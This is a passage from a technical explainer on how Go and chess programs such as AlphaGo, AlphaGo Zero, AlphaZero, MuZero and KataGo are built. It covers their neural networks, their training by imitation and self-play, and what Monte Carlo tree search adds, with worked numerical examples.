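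Some of the hand-written features fill this gap. The ladder grids give the network the result of a chase that may end outside the window, and the liberty counts can cover a string of stones that winds across half the board. The value network doesn't have the same limit, because each of its 256 units draws on all 361 points, though only after the convolutions have reduced each point to one number.

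### What the hand-written features were worth

Silver and colleagues report that the policy network predicted 57.0% of human moves with all its input features, and 55.7% with only the stones and the move history. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the hand-written features, because the first network also had 256 filters per layer and the second had 192. The paper's detailed results include a fairer comparison, in which every network has 192 filters and evaluates one board orientation. The games in the last two columns are against AlphaGo's own policy network (bottom row), so a 50% win rate means equal strength.

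| Input | Grids | Human moves predicted | Games won without search | Games won with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stones only | 4 | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| Plus move history | 12 | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| Plus liberties | 20 | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| All features | 48 | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

The hand-written features appear to matter even less for prediction in the fair comparison, where removing all of them lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. But removing them also reduces the share of games won without search from 50% to 30%. A liberty count or a ladder presumably decides the right move in only a few positions per game, so mistakes in those positions barely lower average accuracy, but they can still lose a large group and with it the game. Coulom's model had a similar problem when it played without search.

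The move history does the opposite in games without search. It raises accuracy by 7 points but wins by only 5, probably because people tend to answer their opponent's last move, so knowing that move helps predict the reply even when the reply is not good Go. With search, adding the history raises wins from 15% to 34%.

### AlphaGo Zero's single, deeper network

AlphaGo Zero dropped the hand-written features. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe an input of only 17 grids. Eight show the player's own stones now and at the seven previous turns, eight show the opponent's stones at the same turns, and one gives the colour to play. The network needs the history because the current stones don't always determine which moves are legal, since the rules forbid certain repetitions of earlier positions.

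The network is also much deeper. It starts with one convolution of 256 filters, each 3 by 3, followed by 19 residual blocks, which DeepMind counts as 20 blocks in total. A residual block contains two convolutions and adds its input to their result. Suppose three of the numbers at a point are (0.9, 0.0, 0.4) and the two convolutions produce (−0.2, 0.5, 0.0). The block outputs the sum, (0.7, 0.5, 0.4), so it only has to compute a correction. In a network without these additions, every layer has to reproduce whatever the later layers will need, and the training signal weakens or gets distorted on its way back through many layers. The additions give both the information and the training signal a direct path through the network.

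The network has one convolution followed by 19 blocks of two, for a total of 39 layers that together reach 39 points on each side, a window 79 points wide. By the eighteenth layer, in the ninth residual block, any stone on the board can affect the numbers at any point, and 21 layers remain to process the result. This network has about 23 million weights. DeepMind's final version had 40 blocks and twice as many weights.

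The move and the forecast both come from these shared layers, after which the network splits into two short branches called heads. The policy head outputs 362 scores, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value head outputs a single number between −1 and 1, as the old value network did.

To test how well this design works without hand-written features, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it on the same collection of human games that AlphaGo had used. From stones and history alone, it predicted 60.4% of the moves, compared with 57.0% for AlphaGo's network with all 48 grids. The training differed in other ways too, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of depth. Still, the result is strong evidence that a network can predict moves well without being given liberty counts.

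DeepMind also compared the two designs directly. It trained four versions on the last 2 million games that one run of AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The versions covered every combination of plain or residual layers with separate networks or a shared one for policy and value. Each version then played using AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds a move. Residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and sharing one network added about another 600. A 600-point lead means winning about 97 games in 100.

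Some of the 600-point gain attributed to residual layers probably comes from the network's greater depth and reach. The residual network had 20 blocks, or 39 layers, which made it more than three times as deep as the 12-layer plain network. Unlike the plain network, it could also carry information from one edge of the board to the other. But residual layers are meant to make such depth practical, and a plain network with 39 layers might have trained badly.

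Sharing the layers slightly lowered the accuracy of the move predictions but improved the forecasts of the winner. The program also became stronger, partly because it evaluates one network per position instead of two and can search more in five seconds. But Silver and colleagues think the main reason is that training for both tasks forces the layers to compute something useful for both. A comment under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, apparently by KataGo's author, David Wu, supports this. He had trained a small network only to predict human moves, with no information about who won, and found that it computed something a Go player would recognise as a forecast of territory. If choosing a move already requires an estimate of territory, training to forecast the winner would plausibly improve the same layers.

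### KataGo's networks in 2026

KataGo began with AlphaGo Zero's design and a few changes. Wu put some hand-written input features back in, including liberties and ladders. AlphaGo Zero had reached the top without them, but Wu had far less computing power than DeepMind, and supplying these features meant the network didn't have to learn them. He also added global pooling. At certain layers, the network takes the average and the maximum of a grid over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. This helps in a ko fight, where two players take turns capturing a single stone and each must play elsewhere before recapturing. The outcome depends on how many good threats there are on the rest of the board.

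In January 2023, KataGo's *Releases* introduced a "nested residual bottleneck structure". Each block shortens the list of numbers at every point, does its 3 by 3 convolutions on the shorter list inside smaller residual blocks, and then restores the list's length. The computation a convolution needs grows with the square of that length, so the network can have more layers without taking longer to run. According to KataGo's website, an 18-block network of this type was about as strong as the old 60-block networks and should run faster. Larger networks followed, with 28 blocks in 2024 and 40 in April 2026.

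The KataGo project then moved away from convolutional networks. On 29 July 2026 it released its first official version that could run transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and on 25 August it announced that it was switching its training games to them. By mid-November a transformer had the highest rating of all KataGo's networks. The code b11c768 in its name means, by KataGo's usual system, that it has 11 blocks and a list of 768 numbers at each point.

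A transformer passes information between points by attention. It computes three new lists from the list of numbers at each point, called the query, the key and the value (unrelated to the value network). To update point a, it scores every point by multiplying a's query by that point's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Softmax turns the scores into shares, and point a receives a mixture of all the values in those proportions. With three points and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the shares would be 79% for the point that scored 2 and just under 11% for each of the others.

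Standard attention differs from a convolution in two ways. Every point can draw on every other in a single layer, so the calculation of reach no longer matters. The shares also depend on what is on the board. Filter A's weight for "one point to the right" is the same in every position, while in a transformer a stone at the far end of the board can have a large share in one position and almost none in the next. The drawback is that attention by itself ignores where the points are, so the designers have to supply each point's location as extra numbers, whereas a convolution has the information about which points are neighbours built in.

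Chess programs have made the same change. *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) describes a transformer that treats each square of the board as a separate unit. The transformer added more than 100 Elo points to the strength of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on DeepMind's methods. Leela then won tournaments against Stockfish, its main rival.

KataGo's ratings come from games in which both networks get the same number of visits, however long each visit takes, which favours large, slow networks. That probably doesn't explain the transformers' lead, because KataGo's developers describe them as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". In September the developers wrote that training problems were probably making the transformers weaker than they should be, and that they were trying out fixes.

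## How the networks are trained: imitation, self-play and forecasts of the winner

The patterns a network learns depend heavily on what its training rewards. DeepMind trained AlphaGo first to copy strong players, then to win games against itself, and finally to forecast who would win from a given position.

### Copying strong players

Silver and colleagues started with 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played on KGS, an internet Go server. They kept a million positions aside for testing. For each of the others, the policy network gives every legal move a probability, and the training program measures how badly the network did:

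> error = −log p(the move the player chose)

The error is 0 if the network assigned the player's move a probability of 100%, about 1.1 at 33%, and about 4.6 at 1%. It is therefore largest when the network assigned a very low probability to the move a strong player made.

Take the invaded corner again, with the same three scores as before, and suppose the player in the record blocked at b. Calculus gives a simple rule for reducing the error:

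> change in a move's score = step size × (target − probability)

The target is 1 for the move the player chose and 0 for all others. With a step size of 0.1, one update looks like this:

| Move | Probability before | Target | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block at a | 60.3% | 0 | −0.060 | 57.5% |
| Block at b | 33.1% | 1 | +0.067 | 35.8% |
| Elsewhere | 6.7% | 0 | −0.007 | 6.7% |

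The program can change the scores only by changing the weights that produce them. Suppose one of the 192 grids entering the last filter holds 0.9 at point b, 0.2 at point a and 0 elsewhere. The weight on that grid increases by 0.1 × (0.669 × 0.9 − 0.603 × 0.2), or about 0.048. In general, the weight on a feature increases when the feature is stronger where the player moved than where the network predicted a move.

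This is close to Coulom's correction, except that he divided the actual count of expert choices by the expected one, and this rule in effect subtracts one from the other. The bigger difference is that training here changes the features themselves as well as how much each one counts. The same calculus shows that the error would have been smaller if the 0.9 at point b had been a bit larger, so the program adjusts the filters that produced the 0.9 in the layer below, then the filters below those, and so on down to the stones.

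The real step size was far smaller, 0.003 at first, and the program averaged each update over 16 positions. It made 340 million updates in three weeks on 50 graphics processors. Each position therefore came up about 24 times in each of its eight orientations. The best version reached 57.0% accuracy on unseen positions, compared with 44.4% for the best previous result from another group.

### Learning from wins and losses

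A perfect imitator would copy the players' mistakes too, and it has no reason to prefer a winning move to a popular one. In the second stage, DeepMind made a copy of the imitation network and had it play against earlier versions of itself, picked at random so that it wouldn't specialise in beating one opponent. The update rule is nearly the same as before:

> change in weights ∝ z × (direction that raises log p of the move played)

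Here z is +1 if the player who made the move won the game and −1 if that player lost. The table shows the update if the network blocks at b and wins. If it loses, every change reverses, and the probability of b drops from 33.1% to 30.4%.

This is a crude signal. If a player loses a 200-move game through a single blunder, the program makes all of that player's hundred or so moves less likely, including the ones that were fine. Training works only because good moves turn up more often in won games than in lost ones, so the mistaken changes tend to cancel out over many games, and DeepMind ran 1.28 million games in one day.

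On a second run, Silver and colleagues reduced the noise by replacing z with z − v, where v is the value network's forecast. A win from a position with a forecast of +0.9 then counts for only 0.1, and a loss counts for −1.9. They report a small improvement.

The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% against Pachi without looking ahead at all. Pachi is a free program of about 2-dan amateur strength, and it ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

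AlphaGo's search worked better when the network trained to imitate human players suggested moves than when the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning did. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The stronger network was mainly useful for producing games to train the value network.

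### Forecasting the winner

The value network's error is the squared distance between its forecast and the result:

> error = (z − v)²

In the earlier example, the raw output was 0.5 and the forecast was 0.46, a 73% chance of winning. If the player then loses, the error is (−1 − 0.46)², or about 2.1. One update with a step size of 0.1 lowers the raw output to 0.385 and the forecast chance of winning to 68%.

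A player with a 73% chance of winning should still lose 27 games in 100, so a single loss doesn't mean the forecast was wrong. Over many similar positions, training on wins raises the forecast v and training on losses lowers it. The squared error is smallest when v equals the average result, which is 0.46 for 73 wins scored as +1 and 27 losses scored as −1.

DeepMind first trained the value network to predict the winner of each human game from every position in it. The error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised the results of particular games instead of learning to judge positions.

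The value network could easily memorise results because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and have the same winner. The 29 million training positions came from only 160,000 games, or about 180 positions per game, and a network with some four million weights has enough capacity to memorise that many results. If it can recognise a game by an unusual arrangement in one corner, it can give the right winner without assessing the rest of the board. The policy network had less opportunity to memorise, because each position came with its own move to predict. The version used in matches predicted 58.0% of the moves it had trained on and 55.4% of new ones.

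DeepMind generated a new set of 30 million positions, each from a different game. For each game, the program picked a random move number up to 450. The imitation network played both sides until just before that move, the program made one random legal move, and the reinforced network played the rest. Only the position right after the random move went into the training set, together with the final result.

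| Training data | Separate results | Error on training positions | Error on new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole human games | 160,000 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position per self-play game | 30 million | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The error on the training positions went up, as expected if the network could no longer rely on memory. The drop from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret, because the new positions in the second row come from self-play and may have been easier or harder to judge than those from human games. The gap between training positions and new ones almost disappeared, which is better evidence that the network was not relying on memory. A lookup table would do perfectly on the positions it had stored and be useless on the rest. The second network did about equally well on both, so it must have used something that positions from different games have in common.

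Human games can also produce a value network that generalises to new positions. DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero's design on the KGS games, using shared layers to predict both moves and winners. The error in predicting the winner counted for only a hundredth as much as the error in predicting moves. Silver and colleagues report winner-prediction errors of 0.177 on training positions and 0.185 on new ones. Training fitted the shared layers mainly to move prediction, which presumably left little scope for memorising winners.

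One way to estimate who is ahead in a position is to have the reinforced network play it out many times and count the wins. A single forecast from the value network, which was trained on self-play games, came close to the accuracy of that method with 15,000 times less computation.

### AlphaGo Zero's loop

By the time AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, DeepMind was training the value network on games that the full program had played with search, and had repeated the process several times. AlphaGo Zero trained only on such games, with no human games and a single network that started from random weights.

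In every position, the program runs a search of 1,600 visits guided by the network, and usually ends up with better moves than the network would suggest alone. Suppose the search of the invaded corner spends 400 visits on the block at a, 1,120 on the block at b and 80 elsewhere. The shares, 25%, 70% and 5%, become the network's new targets. The program plays a move, continues to the end of the game and records who won. The network then trains to reduce this error:

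> error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c × (sum of all squared weights)

The first term is the value error from before. The second term is summed over all moves, where π (pi) is the share the search gives each move and p is the probability the network gives it. The last term, with c set at 0.0001, discourages large weights, which makes memorising harder.

The second term is the same imitation error, with the search instead of a human expert supplying the target. The push on each score is still proportional to target minus probability, which gives −0.35, +0.37 and −0.02 for the three moves. The search's shares also show that move a was a reasonable second choice, which a human game record would not show because it contains only the move played. The improved network gives the next search better suggestions, so the search finds even better moves, which become the next targets.

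A program that learns from its own forecasts could easily keep training without improving. The result of each game prevents this, because ordinary code determines the winner from the rules. The first forecasts are worthless, but even random games end with a winner. Presumably the network first learns to judge nearly finished boards, which lets the search choose better moves shortly before the end, and the forecasts then become reliable for earlier and earlier positions.

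The program also has to try moves that it doesn't yet rate highly. At the start of each search, DeepMind mixed 25% random noise into the network's move probabilities. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program chose each move at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited it, so that the games would differ. After every 1,000 training updates, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them.

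In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while the older version used 48.

### Agreeing with people and playing well

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo Zero and its human-trained counterpart on professional games that neither had trained on. In the last column, forecasting a 50% chance of winning every time would give an error of 0.25.

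| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in forecasting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting the winners of the professionals' games, though this comparison is a little unfair because the human-trained network's training put so little weight on predicting winners.

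A network that had never seen a human game picked the professional's move 49% of the time. Some of those moves must have been obvious, such as saving a large group from capture. Even so, the rate is well above the 34.9% that Coulom's model reached after training on human games, though the two were tested on different sets of games. This suggests that much of what people call good shape follows from the rules of Go and isn't just a convention among players.

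In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the program's strength to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. The 100–0 result alone doesn't show this, because the loser also had an older network design and a different training method. The version that beat Ke Jie is a better comparison because it used the same design and self-play method but began with human games and kept the handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Human games therefore weren't necessary, and they may have done some harm, but the match doesn't separate their effect from that of the features.

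### Corner sequences found and abandoned

Go players study standard corner sequences, called joseki, much as chess players study openings. DeepMind tracked how often these sequences appeared in AlphaGo Zero's training games and published sample games from different stages of training.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero mostly tried to capture stones, like a human beginner. At ten hours, the corner sequence it played most often was one that Silver and colleagues call weak. The sample game from 19 hours shows the basics of life and death, influence and territory. At 47 hours, the most frequent corner sequence was a version of the 3-3 invasion that professionals also play, but the program later played a new variation more often. A game from 70 hours has several battles and a complicated ko fight, and White wins by half a point.

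The program also found five joseki that are common among professionals, including the small avalanche. DeepMind dates each discovery by its first appearance, which is weak evidence of learning because a short sequence can come up by chance in millions of games. How often the program plays a sequence is better evidence. The program didn't always learn things in the order people do. It learned to handle ladders, which people meet in their first lessons, only much later in training.

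Something similar happened in Leela Zero, a public project that repeated AlphaGo Zero's training on volunteers' computers. According to 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version*, a simple reply to the 3-3 invasion appeared about a third of the way through training and was most common around two thirds of the way through. The program then played it less often, in favour of a better reply that AlphaGo had popularised.

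With a hand-written pattern, somebody would have had to notice that the simple reply was inferior and edit the database. In self-play, the search starts visiting the better reply more often once the network can evaluate the resulting positions well enough, and the next round of training lowers the old reply's probability. People were slower to change their minds about the invasion itself. DeepMind (2017) wrote that an earlier version of AlphaGo often invaded at 3-3 early in the game, which went against conventional theory but proved sound on closer inspection.

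### AlphaZero: the same method for other games

AlphaGo Zero used the fact that a Go board can be rotated and reflected. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero did not use these symmetries, because chess pawns move in only one direction. It forecast the expected result instead of the chance of winning, to allow for draws, and updated one network continuously without the 55% test. The error formula stayed the same. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game with almost identical settings, using 5,000 of its chips to generate the games.

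The preprint reported training on 21 million Go games in 34 hours and a 60–40 win over the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), which summarises the full evaluation a year later, gives 13 days of training for Go and a 61% score against AlphaGo Zero. In chess, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 out of 1,000 against Stockfish, which used a handcrafted evaluation. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, it won 91.2% of its games against the champion program Elmo.

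The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. For Go, it matters more that AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero without using the board's eight rotations and reflections in training. It had to learn from its games that a shape works the same way in every corner. Its huge computing power probably made up for much of the lost efficiency.

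### MuZero: learning the consequences of a move

AlphaZero's search still relied on explicit rules in three places. Ordinary code worked out the board after each imagined move, listed the legal moves and recognised the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with a network. Their program, MuZero, has three parts:

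> s₀ = h(the board and its recent history)
> sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, the next move)
> move probabilities and forecast = f(sₖ)

The first part, h, turns the real board into a learned representation, s₀. The second, g, takes that representation and an imagined move and computes a new one, which stands in for the board after the move. The third, f, does the job of AlphaZero's network. (For games with points along the way, g also predicts the points.)

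In training, MuZero starts from a position in a finished game and applies g to the next five moves of that game in order. At each step, the training program compares f's move probabilities with the share of the search each move received in the real position, and f's forecast with the actual winner. The error doesn't measure whether s₅ still shows where the stones are. If a move captures a group, the numbers g produces have to change so that the later predictions are right, but they don't have to represent the board with the group removed.

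MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go, with 16 residual blocks per evaluation instead of 20. It also kept pace with AlphaZero when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training. Small errors in MuZero's imagined board could have built up as the search got deeper, whereas AlphaZero's code always computes the board correctly. The same method set a new record across 57 Atari video games without being given their rules.

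MuZero still relies on code for some of the rules, although the abstract describes it as having no knowledge of them. The code supplies the legal moves in the real position and determines who has won the finished game. But inside the search, the program never looks up what a move does. A learned representation can replace even the rule of capture, one of the clearest explicit symbolic rules in Go, with no loss of strength.

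### KataGo: more to learn from each game

DeepMind's methods needed computing power that hardly anyone else had. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's re-creation of AlphaZero for Go, used 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors, with 4.2 million self-play games. He estimates that this took about a fiftieth of the computation.

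A large part of the waste, Wu argues, comes from the value target. A game of 200 or more moves yields a single bit, won or lost, and if Black lost because the network misjudged one corner, nothing in that bit points to the corner. So KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board. The error for ownership is

> error = −w × Σ log p(the player who finally owned the point)

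summed over all points, where w is a small constant. (If the players share a point, each counts half.) Suppose the network gave Black a 90% chance of owning every point in a corner, and White took ten of them. Each of those ten adds −log 0.1, or 2.3, to the sum, while a correctly predicted point adds only 0.1. The training signal is then concentrated on the part of the board where the judgement went wrong.

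Bouzy's Indigo also estimated ownership point by point, using hand-written rules about eyes and open space. Wu later trained a network to predict the same quantity. Choosing ownership as a target drew on human knowledge of Go, but the network had to learn how to predict it.

KataGo also varies how long it searches. Longer searches give better targets for the moves but leave time for fewer games, and so produce fewer results to learn from. At first KataGo used up to 600 visits on a random quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the positions with long searches. That averages 225 visits a turn, so it could play more than twice as many games as with 600 on every turn.

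To measure how much each component helped, Wu repeated roughly the first two days of training, removing one component each time. The table shows how many times as much training the program needed to reach the same strength without each one.

| Component removed | Training time |
|---|---|
| Ownership and score predictions | × 1.65 |
| Global pooling | × 1.60 |
| Go-specific input features and endgame shortcuts | × 1.55 |
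| Mixture of long and short searches | × 1.37 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | × 1.30 |
| Forced trials of unlikely moves, with wasted visits removed from the targets | × 1.25 |

The factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short runs understate some of the gains, and attributes part of the remaining difference to engineering. The two entries that depend most on knowledge of Go (the input features, and the ownership and score predictions) together account for a factor of about 2.6.

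The KataGo training run in Wu's paper took 513 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor working for one day). By 2022, the latest networks had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

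## What search adds to pattern recognition

A policy network can play Go by itself if the program plays the move with the highest probability. In its matches, AlphaGo also tried out moves on an imaginary board, ran its networks on the positions that followed, and sometimes chose a different move from the one the policy network had rated highest. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, was about ten years old by then. Crazy Stone and Pachi already used it, and Silver and colleagues added the deep networks.

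### One visit, step by step

The program keeps a tree of positions. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each branch leads to a new position with branches of its own. For every branch the program stores three numbers: P, the policy network's probability for the move; N, the number of visits so far; and Q, the average of the evaluations those visits produced. Q runs from −1 to +1, like the value network's forecasts. A visit has four steps:

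1. Selection. Starting from the root, the program follows the branch with the highest score, does the same from the next position, and carries on until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds the new position to the tree and runs the policy network on it once, which gives every legal move there its P.
3. Evaluation. It estimates who is winning in that position.
4. Backup. It goes back up the path, adds 1 to the N of each branch it used and works the new evaluation into each Q. The sign flips at every level, because what is good for White is bad for Black.

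To save computation, AlphaGo added a position to its search tree only after the branch leading to it had been visited about 40 times, whereas AlphaGo Zero added it on the first visit.

The score in the first step is the heart of the method:

> score = Q + c × P × √(all visits to the position) / (1 + N)

The first term reflects the search's results for the move so far. The rest is a bonus for trying the move, scaled by the constant c (AlphaGo used 5 against Fan Hui). A high P gives a move a large bonus at the start. Each visit to the move raises N and shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise it, so the search eventually tries neglected moves.

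When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest Q would be riskier, since a move with two visits can have a high average by luck. The program keeps the part of the tree below the chosen move for the next turn. AlphaGo resigned if its best Q fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

### An unlikely move overtakes the others

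In the invaded corner example, the rounded probabilities are 0.6 for the block at a, 0.3 for the block at b, and 0.1 for c, a move elsewhere on the board. Suppose that each visit returns an evaluation of 0.1 for a, −0.1 for b, and 0.5 for c. The program can learn these values only by visiting the moves. To keep the arithmetic simple, the constant is 1 and an unvisited move has a Q of 0.

All the bonuses are zero before the first visit, so we assume that visit goes to the most probable move. The table shows some of the later choices.

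| Visits so far (a, b, c) | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.383 | 0.424 | 0.141 | b |
| 8, 2, 0 | 0.311 | 0.216 | 0.316 | c |
| 8, 2, 1 | 0.321 | 0.232 | 0.666 | c |
| 8, 2, 29 | 0.516 | 0.525 | 0.521 | b |

For the second row, √10 is 3.162. The score of a is 0.1 + 0.6 × 3.162 / 9, or 0.311, and the score of c is 0 + 0.1 × 3.162 / 1, or 0.316, so the eleventh visit goes to c. That visit returns a value of 0.5, which raises c's score to 0.666. c then gets every visit through the 39th, passing a's total at the 19th. After 40 visits the counts are 8, 3 and 29, and the program plays c, the move to which the network gave the lowest probability.

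One lucky evaluation wouldn't have kept the search on c. If the second visit had returned −0.3, c's average would have dropped to 0.1 and its score to about 0.22, and the search would have gone back to a.

In a real search, unlike in this example, evaluations change. The selection rule also chooses the opponent's replies, using the same formula from the opponent's side, and concentrates on the replies that work best. This lets the search catch blunders. If c looks good only until White finds the right reply, its Q falls as more of the visits include that reply.

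Since ordinary code keeps track of the imaginary board, the search combines exact bookkeeping with learned guesses. (Whether that makes it a symbolic method is a matter of dispute.)

### Forecasts, playouts, or both

AlphaGo evaluated each position in two ways and gave the two results equal weight. It used the value network's forecast, and it ran a playout, in which it quickly played the game to the end once and recorded who won.

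The policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, which was too slow for playouts, so AlphaGo used a much cruder model that took 2 microseconds. This model was a relative of Coulom's, built from small arrangements of stones and a few handcrafted features, and it predicted only 24.2% of human moves. Half of every full evaluation came from this model, with its readable local patterns, rather than from the deep networks AlphaGo is famous for.

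Silver and colleagues switched the components off in turn and ran a tournament between the resulting programs at five seconds per move. In the table, "small patterns" means that a slightly richer version of the playout model suggested moves in place of the policy network.

| Moves suggested by | Positions judged by | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network | Playouts | 2,416 |
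| Policy network | Value network | 2,177 |
| Small patterns | Value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Small patterns | Value network | 1,655 |
| Policy network | No search | 1,517 |
| Small patterns | Playouts | 1,457 |

AlphaGo played better with playouts alone than with the value network alone, but the 239-point rating gap between the two versions overstates the difference. A gap that size implies that the playout version should win 80% of their games, but it won only 61%. The version that used both won 99% of its games against the value-network version and 95% against the playout version.

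The value network and the playouts presumably make different mistakes. Silver and colleagues describe the network's evaluation as an approximation to the outcome of games between strong players, and a playout as an exact result from a game between weak ones. The network could be slightly wrong about whether a group will survive, while a playout continues until the group lives or dies, even if poor moves lead to that result. AlphaGo Zero later dropped playouts altogether, and its value forecasts were evidently good enough without them.

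The table also shows why AlphaGo's strength can't be divided into percentages for recognition and looking ahead. The policy network without search rated 1,517, and search with small patterns and playouts rated 1,457. Adding the policy network to that search raised the rating to 2,416, about 900 points above either alone, which means winning more than 99 games in 100 against either. Each makes the other more useful, because the network's good suggestions keep the search from wasting visits and the search removes the worst suggestions.

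Recognition can still beat search when it is good enough and the search is poorly informed. The self-play policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi. Even the imitation network, which had only learned to copy human moves, won 55% against Pachi in the tournament above, but it won only 8% against Crazy Stone, the best commercial program of the time.

More search made AlphaGo stronger, but the gains shrank. AlphaGo was rated 2,181 with one graphics processor running its networks, 2,738 with two, 2,850 with four and 2,890 with eight. The version that beat Fan Hui used 176 and was only 250 points stronger than the eight-processor version. All of these versions examined far fewer positions than chess programs did. Silver and colleagues say AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

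### AlphaGo Zero with the search switched off

AlphaGo Zero gives a cleaner comparison because it uses a single network to evaluate both moves and positions. DeepMind entered two versions of the fully trained program in a tournament. One version searched for five seconds a move, and the other played the network's most probable move without searching. Silver and colleagues rate the version with search at 5,185 and the one without at 3,055.

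The gap is 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the bare network's chance of beating the full program is

> 1 / (1 + 10^(2130/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^5.325)

or about one game in 200,000. No one has played 200,000 games to check. The rating comes from chains of results against opponents in between, and the formula is least trustworthy at distances like this. Silver and colleagues also found that ratings from games among AlphaGo versions came out unrealistically high, so they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to anchor the scale to human players. But one doesn't need the exact number to see that the bare network would lose practically every time.

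By 2017, pattern recognition alone, with no look-ahead during play, had reached about the level of a European professional. Fan Hui had been rated 2,908 on the same scale, so the bare network should win roughly 70% of games against him. It should win about 37% against the version of AlphaGo that beat him, which used search and 176 processors and was rated 3,144. It should win about 2% against the version that beat Lee Sedol, which was rated 3,739.

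Although the bare network plays without search, it was trained on the searches from 29 million games.

### Chess without search

Researchers have since taken this further in chess, where looking ahead had always seemed more important than in Go. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The resulting 15.3 billion scores would have taken one copy of Stockfish 8,864 days, or about 24 years, to produce.

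They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the scores. The network receives a position and one possible move, and forecasts the winning chance that Stockfish would give that move. It never receives the board after the move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the best forecast.

The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Memory can't explain this rating, since chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before. The program also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data. A puzzle counts as solved only if the program finds the whole sequence of moves, and it had to find each move without planning the next.

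Two facts qualify the network's 2,895 rating. First, the same network rated only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups of players seldom meet and so their ratings may not match, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Second, the network had help from Stockfish, a program that searches, in finishing won games. In completely won positions, many moves get a forecast near 100%, and the network, which has no record of its earlier moves, could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all had forecasts above 99%, the program therefore played Stockfish's choice.

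Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that measures what search adds to two AlphaZero-type programs. Their own network rated 2,299 on the tournament's scale.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With a search of 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In chess, search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's bare policy network and 566 to Leela's, so the full programs should score about 98% and 96% against their own networks. These gaps are much smaller than the 2,130 points in Go, but they don't show that search matters less in chess, because the chess searches were short, at 400 visits, while AlphaGo Zero had five seconds a move, over ten times as long as in its training games.

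The "value network only" column also involves some looking ahead. To choose a move with a value network, the program has to try each legal move on an imaginary board and evaluate the resulting position, which is a search one move deep. This one-move search alone was worth 215 points to AlphaZero.

The 270-million-weight network remained about 410 points behind the version of Stockfish that had trained it, which means an expected score of roughly 9% against its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues found no clear sign of how to close this gap and suggest that a bigger network may not be enough. Adding layers helped up to about 16 and then stopped helping. (A network with many layers could in principle do some looking ahead internally, which researchers have tested by examining its numbers.)

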